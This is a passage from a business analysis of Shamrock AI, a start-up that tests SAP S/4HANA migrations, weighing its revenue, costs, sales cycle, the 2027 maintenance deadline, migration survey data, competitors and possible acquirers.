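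Revenue for 2027 would also fall short of the annual value of the contracts in force that December. Suppose the company starts the year with three customers and signs another at the start of each month, each paying $200,000 a year. The first three would bring in $600,000 over the year. The other twelve would bring in $1.3 million, because each would be a customer for between one and twelve months. Revenue would then be $1.9 million, although the contracts would be worth $3 million a year. If customers paid annually in advance, the company would collect the full $3 million during the year, so it would be worth offering a discount for early payment.

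The price range also means a few customers will probably dominate revenue. If one pays $2 million and the other fourteen pay $200,000 each, the largest provides 42 per cent of the total and could demand features nobody else needs.

### How far $5 million goes

Keeping most of the staff in India makes the money last much longer. At invented but plausible salaries, a team of 15 people in India at $50,000 a year each and five in the United States at $250,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or about $167,000 a month. If the round had to last two years, that would leave about $42,000 a month for AI models, travel, lawyers and offices. If all 20 worked in the United States, their pay alone would use up the round in a year.

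Fifteen large customers could still be too many for 20 people. Somebody has to fill each customer's knowledge graph, with help from people like the billing manager. If that takes two people six months, twelve new customers need 144 person-months, which would occupy 12 of the 20 staff for a year.

Doing this work from India would cost about $50,000 per customer, a quarter of the lowest annual fee. If customers insisted that the American staff do it, it would cost $250,000, more than the first year's fee on a small contract. The share of the graph that the software can fill by itself therefore affects the company's finances as well as the quality of its tests.

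Slow sales are probably a bigger danger than high costs. If a large company takes nine months to go from a first meeting to a signed contract, any customer signing by the end of 2027 must be in talks by the end of March that year. If one in four talks ends in a contract, winning twelve new customers requires talks with 48 companies, equal to nearly a tenth of the Fortune 500. Five people in the United States could hardly manage that. Introductions from existing customers would improve the odds, as would starting with a small paid trial that a department head can approve.

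Shamrock AI will also need to start raising its next round well before the money runs out. If it spent $208,000 a month and had no revenue, the money would last until October 2028. If raising a round takes six months, the founders would have to begin in spring 2028, when they would have the results for 2027. But if the company hires quickly, it may spend the money in 18 months, at about $278,000 a month. It would then have to start looking for investors in October 2027, before its own target date.

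### How firm the deadline is

SAP customers can still get support after the 2027 deadline. SAP will provide mainstream maintenance, its standard support, until the end of 2027 for the core applications of Business Suite 7, the product family that includes ECC. Customers can then pay for extended maintenance until the end of 2030. Those who decline it get customer-specific maintenance, a more limited service. Some customers plan to use a transition arrangement that gives them until the end of 2033 to finish the move, according to DSAG (2026).

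Extended maintenance adds two percentage points to the rate customers pay on their maintenance base, as E3 Magazine's *Business Suite 7 maintenance until 2027/2030 and S/4 Hana until 2040* explains. The base is the software value SAP uses to calculate the fee. A company with a base of $20 million would pay an extra $400,000 a year, or $1.2 million over all three years.

The surcharge is small compared with the cost of moving. In Natuvion's *2026 Transformation Study*, 53 per cent of respondents typically budgeted between €5 million and €50 million for an IT transformation. A finance director who doubts that the new system is ready could reasonably pay the surcharge and wait.

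The deadline seems to be motivating companies less than it did. In Holland's *SAP ERP Migration and Transformation 2026*, a survey report from the SAP membership group SAPinsider, 38 per cent of respondents named the end of maintenance as a factor driving their strategy, down from 57 per cent a year earlier. It was still the most common answer.

A soft deadline mostly helps Shamrock AI. In Natuvion's survey, 44 per cent of companies planned to take one to two years for their transformation, so many of those that will finish by December 2027 must already be well into the work and have probably chosen their testing tools. Companies that start late will still be choosing tools in 2027 and 2028, when Shamrock AI should have more customers willing to vouch for it.

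### How many migrations are left

Surveys of SAP's customers appear to contradict one another, largely because they measure different stages of the move to S/4HANA. A company may license the software years before it starts migrating, and may run it in one country long before it switches off the old system everywhere.

According to the research firm Gartner, 39 per cent of ECC customers had licensed S/4HANA by the end of 2024. Some articles wrongly give this often-quoted figure as the share that had not. Probably between 20,000 and 25,000 customers still have no licence, according to *ERP Migration and Transformation 2026* (Holland, 2026), the main report on the SAPinsider survey.

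That survey covered 296 SAPinsider members between December 2025 and March 2026. Fifty-five per cent of their organisations had deployed some version of S/4HANA, but only 34 per cent had completed the switch. Holland explains that some companies run both systems in parallel until they are sure the new one works, and that large ones may have several separate ERP systems to move. A deployment can also be only a pilot.

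Other surveys give similar results. Precisely's *New Research Reveals SAP S/4HANA Migration Momentum, Despite Ongoing Automation Challenges* reported that 59 per cent of companies were fully or partly live on S/4HANA in November 2025. Precisely, which sells data and automation software, ran that survey with the user group ASUG, and 173 people answered, according to its *2026 Trends in SAP Automation, Modernization, and BTP Adoption*. The headline of the next edition, which Precisely (2026) released in November, reports that modernisation is gaining momentum while migration challenges grow. IT Reseller (2026) reports a survey of 409 executives for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in which 28 per cent had finished the migration and 42 per cent were in the middle of it.

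| Stage | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed S/4HANA | 39% of ECC customers, end of 2024 | Gartner |
| Fully or partly live | 59% of companies, November 2025 | Precisely and ASUG |
| Deployed some version | 55% of respondents, early 2026 | Holland |
| Carrying out the move | 42% of respondents, 2026 | IT Reseller |
| Finished the move | 28% of respondents, 2026 | IT Reseller |
| Finished the move | 34% of respondents, early 2026 | Holland |

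More companies appear to have deployed the software than had licensed it, partly because Gartner's figure is at least a year older than the surveys. User group members who answer questions about S/4HANA are also likely to be further along than the average customer, so the surveys may understate how much work remains.

ITdaily's *Half of SAP customers will miss the 2027 migration deadline* covers DSAG's survey of German-speaking customers and says that 27 per cent will switch by the end of 2027. DSAG's own release gives 37 per cent, and Constellation Research's *DSAG* repeats that figure, so 27 is probably a slip. ITdaily also applies the results to all German-speaking customers, but DSAG asked only participants who said they planned to invest in ECC. Almost half of those expected to switch by the end of 2030.

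The DSAG survey had 198 participants, and 10 per cent of them planned high or medium investments in ECC. If only they answered the timing question, the 37 per cent would represent about seven companies. DSAG doesn't report how many people answered it, and those planning small investments may have been included, but the figure is a poor basis for estimating a market.

Shamrock AI's best customers in 2027 are companies partway through moving to S/4HANA. In Holland's survey, 22 per cent were implementing it, and about another 21 per cent had deployed it somewhere but not completed the switch. Companies that run the old and new systems side by side can readily compare invoices from both.

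These companies may not stay in that position for long. Thirty-five per cent of Holland's respondents expected to switch during 2026, up from 14 per cent in the previous survey who expected to switch within the year. Holland doubts that companies will switch in 2026 unless their projects were already under way.

These surveys are weak evidence about the companies Shamrock AI wants as customers. Only 7 per cent of Holland's respondents, about 21 people, came from organisations with revenue above $10 billion. SAP was the research partner, and the sponsors included Red Hat and T-Systems, which sell products or services for SAP systems. A company that needs only about a dozen new customers can succeed in a shrinking market, so its prospects depend less on the total number of migrations than on whether it can reach a few dozen very large ones in time.

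### What migrating companies want to buy

Migrations go wrong often enough to create a need for help. Natuvion's survey covered 1,115 people in 15 countries, according to NTT DATA Business Solutions' *Transformation Study 2026* (2026). It found that 82 per cent of companies exceeded their budget and just under 80 per cent finished late. During the project, 71 per cent had to change their method, for example from converting the old system to building a new one. The survey was about IT transformations in general, and Natuvion and NTT DATA Business Solutions, the companies behind it, both sell help with them.

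A product that shortened a large project would easily be worth its fee. If the project team costs $1 million a month, saving one week is worth about $230,000, more than Shamrock AI's lowest annual price. The company would have to show that its tests save a week even after the team has spent time on false alarms.

However, Holland's respondents scored nine challenges of the move, and product and user testing came seventh. Adapting custom code came first, cleansing data third, and connecting other companies' software fourth. The scores ranged only from 4.57 to 5.23, so the ranking is weak evidence, but it suggests that Shamrock AI would do better to present its product as a way to find bad data and broken links between systems. The company's reported graph is meant to help with both.

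Only 26 per cent of the respondents listed automated testing and validation tools among the technologies in their plans. The others could be potential customers, but they may be content with spreadsheets and manual testers, or may expect their consultants to handle the testing.

Just 5 per cent of Holland's respondents did not plan to use a system integrator, a firm that installs and connects business software, for these projects. Thirty-nine per cent wanted integrators to help cleanse data. An integrator could recommend Shamrock AI to several large clients at once, which would shorten the slow search for customers. But it could also see an outside checker as a threat, because any faults the checker finds in a migration may be the integrator's own.

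Shamrock AI's inexperience is another handicap. Three quarters of the respondents said they needed a partner with a proven record of implementing S/4HANA. A tester does a smaller job than an implementer, but a purchasing department may apply the same standard to both. If either of Shamrock AI's two Fortune 100 customers agreed to be named, it could be worth more as a public reference than as a source of revenue.

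SAP's own tools will take some of the remaining business. In the DSAG survey, 24 per cent of companies already used at least part of SAP's toolchain for planning and managing such projects, and another 39 per cent planned to. About a third had no plans to use it, did not know it or did not consider it relevant. These companies are easier to win as customers, though many of DSAG's members are medium-sized firms and Shamrock AI is looking for large ones.

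### After the migration

A customer that buys help with a migration has a reason to leave when the migration ends. Suppose Shamrock AI reaches 15 customers and the average one stays for two years. It would lose seven or eight a year and have to replace them to stay at 15. If it could sell customers something else that kept 80 per cent of them each year, it would need to replace only three. Each sale takes nine months of effort, so that difference could decide whether the business grows.

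Very large companies may take longer to run out of migration work. One with several ERP systems can move them one after another, and what Shamrock AI learns about the company's discounts and approval rules in the first move should speed up the second. Such a customer might pay for four or five years.

Testing continues after the old system has gone, because SAP keeps updating the new one. Among Holland's respondents who had already moved, 44 per cent reported faster and less complex updates. If they install updates more often, they need to repeat their regression tests more often. Shamrock AI could also sell this regression testing, but it would then compete with Tricentis and Panaya for their everyday business.

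Checking agents is the larger ambition, and interest in AI is rising among SAP customers. The share of SAPinsider respondents planning to use SAP's assistant Joule rose from 38 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026. SAP's AI announcements also overtook the end of maintenance as the most common outside influence on migration plans, by 43 per cent to 39. Some companies are therefore moving to S/4HANA partly to get AI, which would make migration customers good prospects for agent checks later.

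Actual use was far behind these plans at the start of the year. In DSAG's survey, 43 per cent of companies were using AI in some form. Of those, 77 per cent had applications in production that used other suppliers' AI, while only 3 per cent had any that used SAP's. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so the number of companies with agents running a critical SAP process must have been very small. This may have changed since the survey closed in January, but a company that planned to depend on income from agent checks in 2027 would be taking a considerable risk.

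The two products also have different buyers. IT departments took part in migration decisions at 84 per cent of the organisations in Holland's survey, and finance departments at 52 per cent, down from 78 per cent the year before. Holland attributes the shift to the pressure of the deadline. But Nallapati's argument about trust depends on people such as the billing manager, who may have had no say in choosing the migration tester. If Shamrock AI deals only with IT during the migration, it will have to start again with new buyers when it wants to sell the agent checks. Asking the billing manager to confirm the facts in the graph would introduce her to the product before then.

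Delays to migrations could give Shamrock AI until 2030 to build this second business, but its seed money will run out about two years earlier. The migration product therefore needs to produce enough revenue, or enough evidence that the tests work, to persuade investors to fund those two years.

### Other start-ups and possible buyers

Several other companies that check AI have raised about as much as Shamrock AI. Pretxt and OpenBox AI also raised $5 million each in 2026, and ChatSee raised $6.5 million. Shamrock AI is therefore not unusually short of money for its stage, but these competitors also promise companies more confidence in their AI.

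With $34 million, JetStream could spend about $1.4 million a month over the same 24 months, nearly seven times as much as Shamrock AI. JetStream monitors agents while they run, whereas Shamrock AI tests migrations before a system goes live. A security chief can switch on monitoring for agents the company already has, but Shamrock AI needs customers whose migration projects have reached the right stage. The SAP deadline helps it get quick decisions from those customers but gives it little to offer others.

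If Shamrock does well, a larger company may want to buy it. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, whose software tests AI models for weaknesses. In September 2025 F5, which sells software for running and protecting applications, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. CalypsoAI tests AI systems by attacking them and blocks misuse while they run. Both companies focused on security, so these deals are only a rough guide to the price of a company that checks business processes.

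A $180 million sale would be worth about seven times the $25 million valuation guessed at earlier. If later funding rounds reduced the seed investors' share by 40 per cent, they would get back a little over four times their money. That would be good for Endiya and Capria but could be awkward for customers. If SAP or another seller of agents bought Shamrock AI, it would be checking its own products, and an integrator that bought it would be checking its own projects. Customers who choose Shamrock AI for its independence would be wise to ask for the right to cancel if it is sold.
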